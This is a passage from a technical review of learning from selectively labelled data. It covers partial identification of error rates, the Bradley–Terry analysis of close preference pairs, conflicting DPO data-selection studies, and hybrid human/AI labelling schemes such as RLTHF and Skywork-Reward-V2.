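Human selection can also leave some cases with no chance of being labeled. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that this is normal because people always decide the easiest cases the same way. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so no data can show how they would have behaved if released. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using the experts' decision as the label where experts nearly always agree, and weighting the remaining cases as usual.

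They tested the method on the first report of possible maltreatment for each of 47,305 children in Allegheny County. They could see the outcome only if a call worker had sent the case for investigation. With the real labels, the method made almost no difference, probably because few reports were of a kind that call workers consistently rejected. In a partly artificial version of the data with many such reports, the model trained without the extra labels did poorly on the rejected reports, and tests on the investigated cases did not reveal this. The method assumes that experts are right when they are consistent. Doing the same on the platform would mean treating the AI's routine decisions as labels, which would record all 180 of its errors as correct answers.

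Another solution, used by Lakkaraju and colleagues, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. The lenient judges' cases reveal outcomes that a stricter judge's decisions would have hidden. An AI that applies one threshold to every case lacks this variation.

### What the missing labels still allow

Even with no assumptions about the missing labels, we can put limits on the average, which economists call partial identification. The platform's AI would make 400 errors on the escalated messages and between 0 and 9,000 on the routine ones, so its error rate is between 4% and 94%. The width of that range equals the coverage, so we learn less from the labels about the AI's overall accuracy as it takes over more of the work.

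D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains the same calculation for loans. When loan officers reject applicants whom an AI would have accepted, nobody learns whether those applicants would have repaid. If they are 15% of all applicants, and wrongly accepting someone counts the same as wrongly rejecting someone, they alone could make the AI's error rate up to 15 percentage points higher or lower than the officers'. D'Amour describes a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that narrows this range by combining outcomes from two groups of decision-makers in a randomised trial.

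Comparing two models can be much easier than measuring the error rate of either one. Suppose a new model would make 250 errors on the escalated messages, the current model makes 400, and the two disagree on 100 of the routine messages. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those messages cannot affect the comparison. In the worst case for the new model, it is wrong on all 100 disagreements and still makes 50 fewer errors overall. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) develops an exact test of this kind for choosing between models that can abstain. It also shows that calculating a separate range for each model is a weaker test. Here, the error rate would be between 4% and 94% for the current model and between 2.5% and 92.5% for the new one, and these ranges overlap too much to show which model is better.

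Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, apply similar reasoning to fairness. They ask whether another algorithm could be more accurate than the current one for each of two groups without treating them more unequally. They fill in every missing label with the current algorithm's decision. This assumption favors the current algorithm as much as possible, so an alternative that meets both conditions under it would meet them whatever the true labels were. Their theorem still requires some labels for every kind of case, so it does not cover a threshold that sorts cases by their recorded features.

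Stronger assumptions give narrower limits. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, assume that similar cases have similar average outcomes, and calculate the best and worst results consistent with that assumption. With this method, the platform could learn a good deal about routine messages just above the confidence threshold, because they resemble the least doubtful messages in the queue, but little about messages the AI is almost certain of, including those it gets wrong.

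### Why uncorrected labels can train a better model

Training on the corrected average does not always produce a better model. Farquhar and colleagues tried it on two kinds of model and got opposite results.

The first was linear regression, in which they fitted a straight line to artificial data that did not quite follow one, using a selection rule that favoured unusual points. Without weights, those points pulled the line away from the rest of the data. Weighting brought the line close to the one they would have got from labelling the whole pool, and its loss on new data was nearly as low as possible even with few labels.

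The second was a neural network with about 80,000 parameters that classified images of handwritten digits. Some digits were rarer than others in the data, and some labels were wrong. The weights removed the bias from the estimated loss without making the estimate noisier, but networks trained with them did slightly worse on new images than networks trained without them. The same happened with pictures of clothing and with a balanced set of digits. With a different type of network, called Monte Carlo dropout, the weights made little difference.

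Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to a second bias, overfitting. A flexible model fits its training cases better than new ones, so the training loss understates the loss on new cases. Selecting hard cases pushes the training loss too high instead. If overfitting lowers the figure by 10 points and selection raises it by 8, the net error is only 2 points, and correcting the selection bias alone increases it to 10. In effect, the extra weight on hard cases keeps the network from fitting its training data too closely.

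Farquhar and colleagues' measurements fit this account. Overfitting was small for the straight line, so removing the selection bias helped. For the digits, overfitting and selection bias were similar in size and opposite in direction. For the clothing, overfitting was much larger than selection bias. They also note that each training case shifts a simple model's predictions everywhere, but in a large network it mostly affects predictions for similar cases, so there is less for the weights to correct.

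The result is a good reason not to assume that weighting will improve a reward model, but it is weaker evidence that training only on escalated cases is safe. The selection rule in the digit experiments was random and gave every image some chance of a label, so no set of cases was entirely excluded. The networks were also tiny by current standards.

Labels chosen for one model may also work poorly for its successor. Van Tulder and Loog argue that no selection method can avoid this for every pair of models, because each method takes fewer labels from some areas, and another model may need those labels. Weighting the labels restores the balance between areas but can't supply the missing detail. In one of their artificial examples, weighting made the results worse, because a single outlier with a large weight was often enough to distort the second model.

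Labels still need correcting when they are used for evaluation. A developer who evaluates a finished model isn't fitting it to the test labels, so there is no overfitting to offset the selection bias. The platform's estimate of 40% is therefore wrong, since the true figure is 5.8%. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using LURE for evaluation because it takes little computation and usually helps. Later researchers have adopted it for language models. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a random sample is also unbiased, so LURE is worth using only if a good selection rule makes the estimate more precise. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) compares its own method with versions of LURE on four benchmarks, using 100 labels each time.

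Selection bias can also change which method appears to be best. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis (Farquhar, 2022), examined judging methods for estimating a network's uncertainty by how well they guide active learning. Removing the selection bias could reverse the ranking of two methods without changing the quality of their uncertainty estimates.

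## What close comparisons teach a reward model

Farquhar and colleagues' image networks learned from labels that were mostly correct. A reward model trained on escalated cases also has to cope with less reliable labels, because many of them record a choice between two outputs of nearly equal quality, and people facing such a choice often pick the slightly worse one. The Bradley–Terry formula lets us calculate how much the model can learn from such a comparison.

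### Strong pushes from unreliable labels

For each preference pair, training minimises the following loss, where m is the model's current margin between the output the person chose and the one they rejected:

loss = −log σ(m)

The slope of this loss determines how hard the label pushes the two scores apart:

push = 1 − σ(m)

The push equals the probability that the model assigned to the choice the person didn't make. If the model gave a choice a 95% probability and the person makes that choice, the push is 0.05. If the person makes the other choice, the push is 0.95 in the other direction.

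The table applies this to pairs with different true margins. The illustration assumes that people choose exactly as the formula predicts and that the model's scores are already correct.

| True margin | Chance that the label favours the better output | Push if it does | Opposite push if it does not | Information about scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
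| 2.4 | 92% | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.09 |

A label for a close pair gives a large push in a direction that is little better than random. Out of 100 labels at a margin of 0.2, about 55 would push by 0.45 and the other 45 would push back by 0.55, so they would cancel out, as they should when the scores are already correct. But most pairs in a training set have only one label, and a large network can fit that label whether it is right or wrong. Even a majority vote of 101 people would pick the better output only about 84% of the time.

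Close pairs are still useful for fine distinctions. A label on a pair with a margin of 0.2 gives about five times as much information about the size of the margin as a label on a pair with a margin of 3.

### What close pairs leave out

Close pairs reveal much less about the overall scale of the rewards. Suppose a reward model's margins are in the right proportion to one another but may all be too large or too small by the same factor. If the true margins were twice the model's, people would pick the better output of a close pair 60% of the time instead of 55%, which is hard to detect without many labels. For a pair with a margin of 2.4 in the model, they would pick the worse output 0.8% of the time instead of 8%, which is much easier to notice.

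If p is the chance that the label favours the better output, the information that one label gives about the scale is:

information = m² × p × (1 − p)

The information one label gives about the scale is about 0.01 at a margin of 0.2 and peaks at 0.44 near a margin of 2.4, so one label at the peak gives as much information as about 44 labels at a margin of 0.2. With 1,000 labels, the estimated scale would typically be off by about 32% at a margin of 0.2 and about 5% at a margin of 2.4. The information falls again for very obvious pairs, because people agree on them almost completely whether the margin is 6 or 12.

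An error in the overall scale of the rewards may not matter much. In reinforcement learning, the developer usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty, so the developer can compensate by adjusting the penalty. Uneven errors are more serious. If a reward model learns the small differences correctly but badly underestimates how much worse an abusive answer is than a polite one, it could score an abusive answer above a polite one that is slightly less accurate.

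The reward model may also learn nothing from people about some qualities. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple reward model that adds up weighted features of an output. In this model, a label changes a feature's weight in proportion to how much the two outputs differ in that feature. If both outputs in every labelled pair are equally polite, no label changes the weight on politeness. A large network starts with some knowledge from earlier training and shares it across features, so it may still score abuse sensibly. But the human labels would give it no direct evidence about abuse, and reinforcement learning could lead the language model towards kinds of output that nobody compared.

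*DA-DPO*, a 2026 paper on models that handle both images and text, reports that dropping the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of pairs brought no consistent improvement. Keeping those pairs but giving them less weight worked better. The paper's explanation is that dropping them also removed some of the variety in the data.

The calculation above applies only to pairs that people find close, and people may not find an escalated pair close. If the AI is unsure which of two chemistry answers is right but any chemist could tell at once, the true margin is large, and the human label is reliable and informative.

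### When raters disagree

Labels can also conflict because people want different things. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that a Bradley–Terry model can represent a split vote only by shrinking the margin. If six of ten raters prefer output A to output B, the best-fitting margin is 0.41, whether all ten found the outputs nearly equal or six strongly preferred A and four strongly preferred B.

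Fang and colleagues therefore study a reward model that gives each output an average reward r and a spread s, which represents how much people's opinions of it vary:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

Here Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. Doubling every r and every s leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine their scale. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model avoids this problem only because it assumes a fixed amount of randomness in people's choices.

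Fang and colleagues' solution adds two coarse ratings of each output on its own, one for whether it clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1. If 84% of raters place an output above the low bar and 50% place it above the high one, its average score is 1 and the spread is 1. If the shares are 69% and 50%, the average is still 1 but the spread is 2. On four data sets with divided opinions, this method produced better reward models and better language models than the alternatives they tested. They derived the ratings from the scores of other reward models or judges, but a platform could ask its own reviewers for them.

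People are also likely to disagree more often on the escalated cases. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of noisy labels in public preference data sets ranges from very low to nearly 50%, and notes that complex or ambiguous prompts lead to more disagreement. Deng and colleagues show that label errors pull a reward model's weights towards zero. For example, if 20% of labels are flipped at random, a true margin of 3 looks like 1.2, and a true margin of 0.2 looks like 0.12. If people's labels are noisier on escalated cases than on routine ones, a model that learns only from escalated cases will tend to underestimate differences in quality.

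*Hidden Consensus* (2026) emphasises that not all of this disagreement is error, so a developer who keeps only the majority's choice may discard a legitimate minority view along with the mistakes.

Developers could recover some of the lost information by keeping labellers' grades of how strongly they prefer an output, instead of reducing each grade to a win or a loss. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), training on the full grades greatly reduced how often a reward model scored the wrong output much higher than the right one.

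### Two experiments with opposite results

Most experiments on which pairs to keep use direct preference optimisation, or DPO, a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It derives a score for each output from the language model itself, known as the implicit reward:

implicit reward = β × log (probability of the output under the trained model / its probability under the starting model)

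The constant β controls how far the model can move from its starting point. DPO takes the implicit reward of the chosen output, subtracts that of the rejected one, and puts this gap into the Bradley–Terry loss. If training has doubled the probability of the chosen output and halved that of the rejected one, the gap is 0.14 when β is 0.1.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that removing the hardest pairs from the training data improves the model's answers. They split a data set in half at random, trained a model on each half, and measured each model's loss on the half it had not seen. They did this three times and ranked the pairs by their average loss. Then they trained new models with DPO on only the easier half. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, this raised win rates by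 9 to 16 percentage points over ordinary DPO. The win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rose from 12.5% to 28.9%.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the hardest pairs exceed what a model of a given size can learn. Their evidence is that larger models did best with a larger share of the data, 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for one with 14 billion.

Another test reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs to check whether they were simply mislabelled. This did not help, but it is weak evidence against mislabelling. If only a minority of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would have introduced more errors than it fixed. Some of the very hardest pairs do look mislabelled. In one, the prompt asks for punctuation, but the label favours an answer that adds a long description of the scenery over one that just adds the punctuation. A more targeted test,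 which used a reward model to find and reverse suspicious labels, raised win rates by less than one point. This is better evidence that wrong labels were not the main cause, provided the reward model could find them.

Removing hard pairs lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The Mistral model scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO but 14.5% after training on only the easier half of the pairs. When 60% of the pairs were kept, it scored 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the loss of mathematical examples, which were often among the harder pairs, and partly to conversational answers that did not follow the required format. The other three models lost much less.

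Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, reached the opposite conclusion. They used an existing Llama 3 model to calculate the implicit reward gap for every pair and kept the 10% with the smallest gaps, which they argue give the strongest training signal. They then trained a reward model on these pairs and tested it on RewardBench. They also trained a language model on them and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length.

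| Data set | Reward model: smallest gaps | Reward model: random 10% | Reward model: all pairs | DPO: smallest gaps | DPO: random 10% | DPO: all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

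Qi and colleagues report that their selection beat training on all the data in over 67.5% of cases. The advantage is mostly in DPO, where the selection won 7 of 8 comparisons, including those without the length correction. For reward models, it won 11 of 20 comparisons, counting both overall scores and scores on separate skills. Training on all the data gave the higher overall score on three of the four data sets.

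The losses were concentrated in reasoning. On the Skywork data, the reward model's reasoning score was 83.5% with all the pairs and 61.4% with the selected tenth. A random tenth did almost as badly, at 63.4%, so the drop probably came from having less data, not from choosing close pairs. On difficult chat questions, the selected pairs raised the score from 68.9% to 77.9%, while a random tenth lowered it to 64.3%.

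### Why the results may differ

The two teams measured the same kind of difficulty, though one used loss and the other used reward gaps. Gao and colleagues' loss is −log σ(gap), so the pairs with the highest loss are those with the smallest gap. If the same model calculated the gaps for both methods, the pairs that one method keeps would be among those that the other throws away.

Both rankings use signed gaps, so they treat the pairs with the most negative gaps as hardest, rather than specifically picking out close pairs. In a pair with a negative gap, the scoring model gives the higher score to the output that the label rejects. If more than 10% of pairs are reversed in this way, the tenth that Qi and colleagues select would consist entirely of reversed pairs. Their argument about strong pushes assumes that the gaps are not negative.

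Deng and colleagues tested reversed and close pairs separately. They trained a small model with DPO on 2,000 pairs at a time and measured how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to reference answers.

| Pairs used for training | Reddit summaries | Helpful and harmless dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most positive implicit gaps | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Gaps near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
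| Most negative implicit gaps | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |

The reversed pairs were by far the worst on all three data sets, while pairs with gaps near zero did slightly worse than a random sample. The training loss on near-zero pairs also stayed high, as it would if their labels were close to random. These results support Gao and colleagues and make Qi and colleagues' success harder to explain. One of Qi and colleagues' results does fit the pattern. When they kept only the 5% of SHP pairs with the smallest gaps, the reward model's score fell from 70.6% to 62.8%, although halving the data may explain part of the drop.

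The scoring model may explain some of the conflict. Gao and colleagues, like Deng and colleagues, calculated gaps with models trained on part of the same data set. A negative gap then means that a label goes against the pattern in the rest of the data, as a mistake would. Qi and colleagues used a model that had already been through its own preference training. A negative gap there might mark a sound preference that the scoring model had never learned and that another model could benefit from learning. But Deng and colleagues also selected pairs with an outside reward model, and the pairs whose labels it contradicted most strongly gave poor results too, scoring 25.8% on UltraFeedback. To settle the question, someone would need to score the same data with both kinds of model and train the same model on each set of results.

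Model size does not resolve the conflict either. Gao and colleagues found that pairs that are hard for a large model are usually hard for a smaller one too. Qi and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to choose pairs with small score gaps, then trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model on them. If small gaps meant that pairs exceeded a model's capacity, the reward model should have done worse than with random pairs, but it did better.

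In Qi and colleagues' DPO experiments, a random tenth of the data beat the full data in 4 of 8 comparisons, so beating the full data was not difficult. Their selection method beat a random tenth by 0.8 to 2.0 points in DPO and by 1.3 to 4.0 points for reward models. They found that what they describe as Gao and colleagues' method usually did slightly worse than random selection in DPO. But they kept only 10% of the pairs, whereas Gao and colleagues kept at least half and warn that keeping too few leaves only the simplest examples. Their description of the method also mentions reward-model uncertainty, which does not match Gao and colleagues' ranking by loss.

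Part of the harm from hard pairs may be specific to DPO. When two answers are very similar, DPO can lower the probability of both, including the one people preferred. Training a separate reward model cannot have this effect, because the reward model only scores outputs. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback pairs by the difference in the ratings that AI systems had given the two answers, a more direct measure of closeness. DPO worked worse as the pairs became closer. But when they used DPO on the clearer pairs and then trained the model to imitate the better answer in the closest 10% or so, its length-corrected win rate rose from 9.4% to 14.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and fell from 20.4% to 16.6% on Arena-Hard.

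Pang and colleagues also reran Gao and colleagues' method. On one Llama model, it raised the ordinary win rate from 16.8% to 30.4% but slightly lowered the length-corrected rate. On a version of that model that already followed instructions well, the length-corrected rate fell from 19.5% to 3.3%. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to produce longer answers, which AI judges often favour, but in their own experiments they found large gains even after correcting for length.

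Gao and colleagues' hard pairs were not especially close in quality. Neither the gap in GPT-4's ratings nor the margin from a separate reward model differed significantly between their easy and hard pairs. Their experiment therefore shows the effect of labels that other models fail to predict, not the effect of near-ties.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, offer a way to reconcile findings of this kind. Earlier studies had reported benefits from pairs with large margins according to a separate reward model, and also from pairs with small implicit margins according to the language model itself. Huang and colleagues combine the two:

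potential = size of the reward model's margin − size of the language model's implicit margin

The score is highest when the reward model rates two answers very differently and the language model has not yet learned that difference. It is low when the reward model rates the answers nearly equally or the language model has already learned the difference. Because the formula ignores signs, it also gives a low score to pairs on which the two models strongly disagree. In one such pair, the reward model favoured an incorrect answer by 6.2 and the language model favoured the correct one by 5.5. A formula that kept the signs would have scored this pair 11.7, about seven times the average, but the actual score was 0.7.

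Huang and colleagues trained two models on the 40% of pairs with the highest potential. The models' length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 2.5 and 6.2 points higher than with a random 40%. Selecting by either margin alone also helped, but less. Huang and colleagues did not test the methods of Gao or Qi, so this explanation of the conflict is plausible but not demonstrated.

None of these experiments collected new human labels from an escalation queue. Gao et al. and Qi et al. selected pairs from existing data sets, and AI systems had supplied most of the labels. In a real queue, a person's judgment replaces the AI's in the cases where the AI is least certain. This could remove some of the wrong labels that make hard pairs harmful, but it could also add new errors, because people are less accurate on these cases too.

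If Huang and colleagues are right, the most valuable escalated cases for training are those where the AI's confidence is low but people find the choice clear. One label per case cannot identify them, because it records which option a person chose but not how clear the choice was. Two or three independent labels, or a rating of how strong the preference is, would help identify them.

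## Human labels for hard pairs, AI labels for easy ones, and random selection

A developer whose reviewers label only the escalated pairs can still train on the routine ones, using the AI's labels. The closest published test of this arrangement is *RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback). Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had an AI label every preference pair, replaced its labels with human ones on the most doubtful pairs, and trained a reward model on a mixture of human and AI labels.

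### How RLTHF divides the labelling

GPT-4o first labels all the pairs, working from a short description of the task and of what makes an answer good. Xu and colleagues train a reward model on these labels and then use it to calculate a signed margin for each pair:

signed margin = r(output the AI preferred) − r(output the AI rejected)

These margins work like the implicit reward gaps in the DPO experiments. A label gets a large positive margin if it fits the pattern in the other labels and a negative margin if it conflicts with that pattern.

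RLTHF sorts the pairs by signed margin and uses the points where the sorted curve bends sharply as rough boundaries between the groups in this table.

| Signed margin | Treatment in the next round |
|---|---|
| Large and positive | The pair enters the training set with its AI label |
| Middling | The pair stays out at first and enters in later rounds |
| Low or somewhat negative | People label a batch of these pairs |
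| Strongly negative | RLTHF reverses the AI's label without asking anyone |

The next training set contains the human-labelled pairs, each repeated four times, and the AI-labelled pairs with large margins. A new reward model trained on this set produces a new ranking, and people label another batch. The back-off ratio controls how many of the doubtful pairs in the middle of the ranking are left out. It starts at 60% and falls to 10% by the sixth round, as the labels become cleaner.

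This differs from a confidence threshold because RLTHF doesn't use GPT-4o's confidence. If GPT-4o confidently makes an isolated mistake, the label won't fit the pattern in the other labels and may be sent to a person. But a mistake that GPT-4o makes consistently becomes part of the pattern. For example, the invented platform's insults in new slang would probably look like easy cases, because a reward model trained on the AI's labels would also learn to treat them as harmless.

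### How much the human labels added

Xu and colleagues tested the method on two public collections of human preferences, HH-RLHF (conversations compared for helpfulness and harmlessness) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). A reward model's accuracy is the share of held-out pairs on which it scores the preferred output higher. On the conversations, accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% after people labelled 6% of the pairs. On the summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after they labelled 7%. The reward models then relabelled the whole collections, and new models trained on those labels reached 91.8% on the conversations and 89.6% on the summaries.

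The 6% is a share of the whole collection, but RLTHF ran on a random quarter of it. People labelled 4% of that quarter in each of six rounds, for a total of 24%, or about 9,700 of 40,000 pairs. Working on a quarter gave better results than spreading the same number of labels over the full collection, but an eighth was sometimes too little data.

Xu and colleagues also used the relabelled data to train a small language model with DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the trained model's answers with those the same model gave before DPO. On the conversations, the trained model won 58.1% of the comparisons, against 55.7% for a model trained entirely on human labels and 49.2% for one trained entirely on GPT-4o's. On the summaries, the figures were 62.3%, 60.2% and 59.2%, in the same order. Xu and colleagues suggest that RLTHF did better than full human labelling because it kept doubtful labels out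 of the reward model's training set.

Per human label, RLTHF also gained 15.9 times as much accuracy on the conversations as labelling random pairs did, and 5.3 times as much on the summaries. The choice of pairs may not be the only reason, because RLTHF also left out doubtful labels and repeated human ones. The random comparison, as Xu and colleagues describe it, did neither and only added human labels for random pairs to the AI's labels. To show how much those two steps matter, the table gives the reward model's accuracy after five rounds in another of their experiments, which started from the weaker GPT-4o mini.

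| Version | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, AI labels only | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Doubtful AI labels left out, no human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels for suspect pairs, nothing left out or repeated | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full RLTHF | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Human labels for the suspect pairs added about one point on their own, and leaving out doubtful AI labels added less than a point on its own. Doing both, and repeating the human labels, added 13 points on the conversations and 9 on the summaries. Xu and colleagues explain that wrong AI labels left in the training set outnumber the corrections and make it harder to find the pairs worth correcting. In a separate test that left out doubtful labels but counted each human label only once, the method improved more slowly at first and caught up later, which suggests that removing doubtful labels matters more than repeating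 human ones.

Nobody tested human labels on random pairs with the same cleaning and repetition, which would have isolated the effect of choosing suspect pairs. The 15.9 therefore measures the whole procedure, and that choice may account for only part of it.

### Whose labels stood in for the human

Whenever RLTHF called for a human label in the experiments, Xu and colleagues took one from the public collection rather than collecting a new one. They had first trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label that contradicted its scores. This changed 25% of the labels on the conversations and 20% on the summaries. They treated the resulting labels as the truth in every experiment.

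The alteration probably corrected more labels than it spoiled. A language model trained on the altered labels won 55.7% of comparisons on the conversations, against 51.0% for one trained on the original labels, and the gain on the summaries was smaller. But the alteration also removes much of the difficulty of labelling hard pairs, because the simulated person never gets tired or contradicts the general pattern, and a reward model can already reproduce the answers.

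Real raters would do worse, mostly on the hard pairs that RLTHF sends to people. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that wrong human labels in the original data tend to fall among these pairs. They expect raters to make fewer mistakes when they have fewer pairs to label, which is plausible but untested. Counting each human label four times also counts each human error four times. On the invented platform, this would raise the share of wrong labels, AI and human combined, from 4.3% to 9.1%.

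The result therefore supports the claim that consistent corrections on a small set of pairs can spread through a reward model to a much larger set. This is narrower than the headline claim of matching full human annotation with 6–7% of the labels. How far corrections from ordinary raters would spread has yet to be measured.

### What the check on easy pairs can detect

RLTHF includes one safeguard for the pairs that people would otherwise never see. Before the corrections begin, people check a sample of pairs with large positive margins, amounting to less than 0.1% of the data. If they often disagree with the AI's labels, the developer rewrites the AI's instructions. Xu and colleagues did not encounter this problem in their experiments.

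A 0.1% sample of the 161,000 conversations is 161 pairs. If people agreed with the AI on all of them, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of the easy labels were wrong. A 0.1% sample of just the quarter that RLTHF was working on would have only about 40 pairs, and the limit would be about 7%.

A check of this size can reveal that the AI has misunderstood the task, which is its stated purpose, but it is unlikely to reveal a rare, consistent mistake. If the AI always mislabels one kind of pair that makes up 0.5% of the easy ones, a sample of 161 has a 45% chance of containing none of them. Even if one turned up, it would look like an ordinary disagreement. Later rounds would not help much, because people then label only pairs with low margins.

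### Other ways to combine human and AI labels

Human labels can also guide the AI's labelling without replacing it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, built a collection of 40 million preference pairs in this way. People first labelled a small set under a strict protocol, with search engines and other tools to help them. A reward model trained on AI labels then took this set as a test. For each pair in the test, the procedure fetched similar pairs from a large unlabelled pool, and the number depended on p, the probability that the reward model gave to the human's choice:

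number fetched = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

For each pair the reward model got wrong, the procedure added eight similar pairs. It added four for a pair the model got right with 60% confidence, and one for a pair it got right with 90% confidence. Several language models labelled the new pairs after seeing similar pairs with their human labels. The procedure ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs.

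The next stage involved no people, and a pair kept its existing label if the reward model was confident in it. The final training set had 26 million pairs, and the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, outscored every earlier open reward model on seven benchmarks. As in RLTHF, no person checked most of the pairs during the process, and people worked on correcting the rest. But here people could use outside tools to settle difficult comparisons, so their labels were probably better than quick judgments on close pairs.

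Another option is to assign more people to pairs on which AI judges disagree. *CropReward* (2026) describes a data set of 106,995 pairs of cropped photographs. Five AI judges voted on each pair. Two people labelled a pair if the judges were unanimous, four if one or two judges dissented from a clear majority or plurality, and six if the vote was closer. The human labellers did not see the AI votes. If they disagreed with each other, another person reviewed the pair.

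This approach keeps human labels on the easy pairs, so people can catch a mistake that all five judges share. It also provides several judgments of each hard pair, where a single label is least reliable. It requires at least 214,000 human judgments, since even the easiest pair needs two.

A stronger AI can also judge the hard pairs in place of a person. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a reward model on 6,766 human-labelled pairs and sent the pairs it was unsure about to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons at length before it answers. They distinguish two reasons for uncertainty. A better judge adds little when the two outputs are nearly equal, but it may well choose correctly when the pair is unlike anything in the training data. Their escalation rule measures only how far a pair lies from the training data,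 so the reward model still judges nearly equal outputs of a familiar kind.

On RewardBench, the reward model alone was right on 87.3% of pairs. Sending the 9% it was most uncertain about to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 89.2%, while sending a random 9% raised it to 87.5%. With 42.5% of pairs sent, accuracy was 91.6% when they were chosen by uncertainty and 89.1% when they were chosen at random. The difference was larger on RM-Bench, a harder test in which style often misleads reward models. Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs there raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%, while sending a random 44% raised it to 77.1%.

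On ordinary chat questions, the reward model scored 95.8% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 95.5%, but the combination scored 98.3%. This can happen only if the reward model judges some pairs itself that DeepSeek-R1 would get wrong, which is a good reason to leave easy cases with the reward model.

The gains shrank when Xu, Lu and colleagues used the combined scores to train a language model. When about 18% of comparisons went to DeepSeek-R1, the trained model's win rate on Arena-Hard was 29.8% if those were the uncertain pairs and 28.5% if they were chosen at random. With the reward model alone, it was 28.1%. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, random selection did slightly better than selection by uncertainty in one of the three comparisons. The researchers suggest that the most uncertain pairs could go to human annotators instead, but they did not test this.

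### When uncertain pairs beat random ones

Active learning research has compared uncertain and random pairs more directly, by giving each method the same number of labels. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, used human comparisons that earlier researchers had collected for about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They trained several small networks on the same labels and measured how much the networks disagreed about each remaining pair:

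disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is the entropy of a prediction, which is 1 bit at 50% and 0 when the prediction is certain. If one network gives the first summary a 90% chance of being preferred and another gives it 10%, the average is 50% and the disagreement is 0.53. If both give it 50%, the average is still 50% but the disagreement is 0. A confidence threshold on the average would treat the two pairs alike, although only the first pair's uncertainty is likely to come from a gap in what the networks have learned.

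Choosing pairs by disagreement alone was no better than choosing at random on the Reddit data. The networks disagreed about many similar pairs at once, and only about 70% of the prompts in each batch were distinct. Melo and colleagues then created BAL-PM by adding a second term that favours prompts unlike those already labelled. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict human choices equally well. The reduction was 68% when they tested the same models on summaries of news articles. On the Reddit data, it stayed at 31–33% when they built the networks on language models with 70 and 140 billion parameters.

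This is good evidence that careful selection can save human labels, but selecting by uncertainty alone was not enough on the main data set. An escalation queue doesn't select for variety, so if the AI is unsure about one kind of case, reviewers may label hundreds of near-duplicates. Melo and colleagues measured how well a reward model predicts people's choices, but did not train a language model with it.

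Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give a theoretical argument for labelling close pairs. They want the reward model to put every pair in the right order. For each pair, they calculate an estimated margin and a confidence interval around it, then choose the pair with the highest priority:

priority = half-width of the interval − size of the estimated margin

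Suppose one pair has an estimated margin of 2, give or take 1.5, and another has a margin of 0.2, give or take 0.6. The first interval is much wider, but it lies entirely above zero, so the order is clear and the priority is −0.5. The second interval includes zero, and its priority is 0.4. Zhao and Jun's method would therefore label the second pair, whereas a method designed only to reduce uncertainty would label the first.

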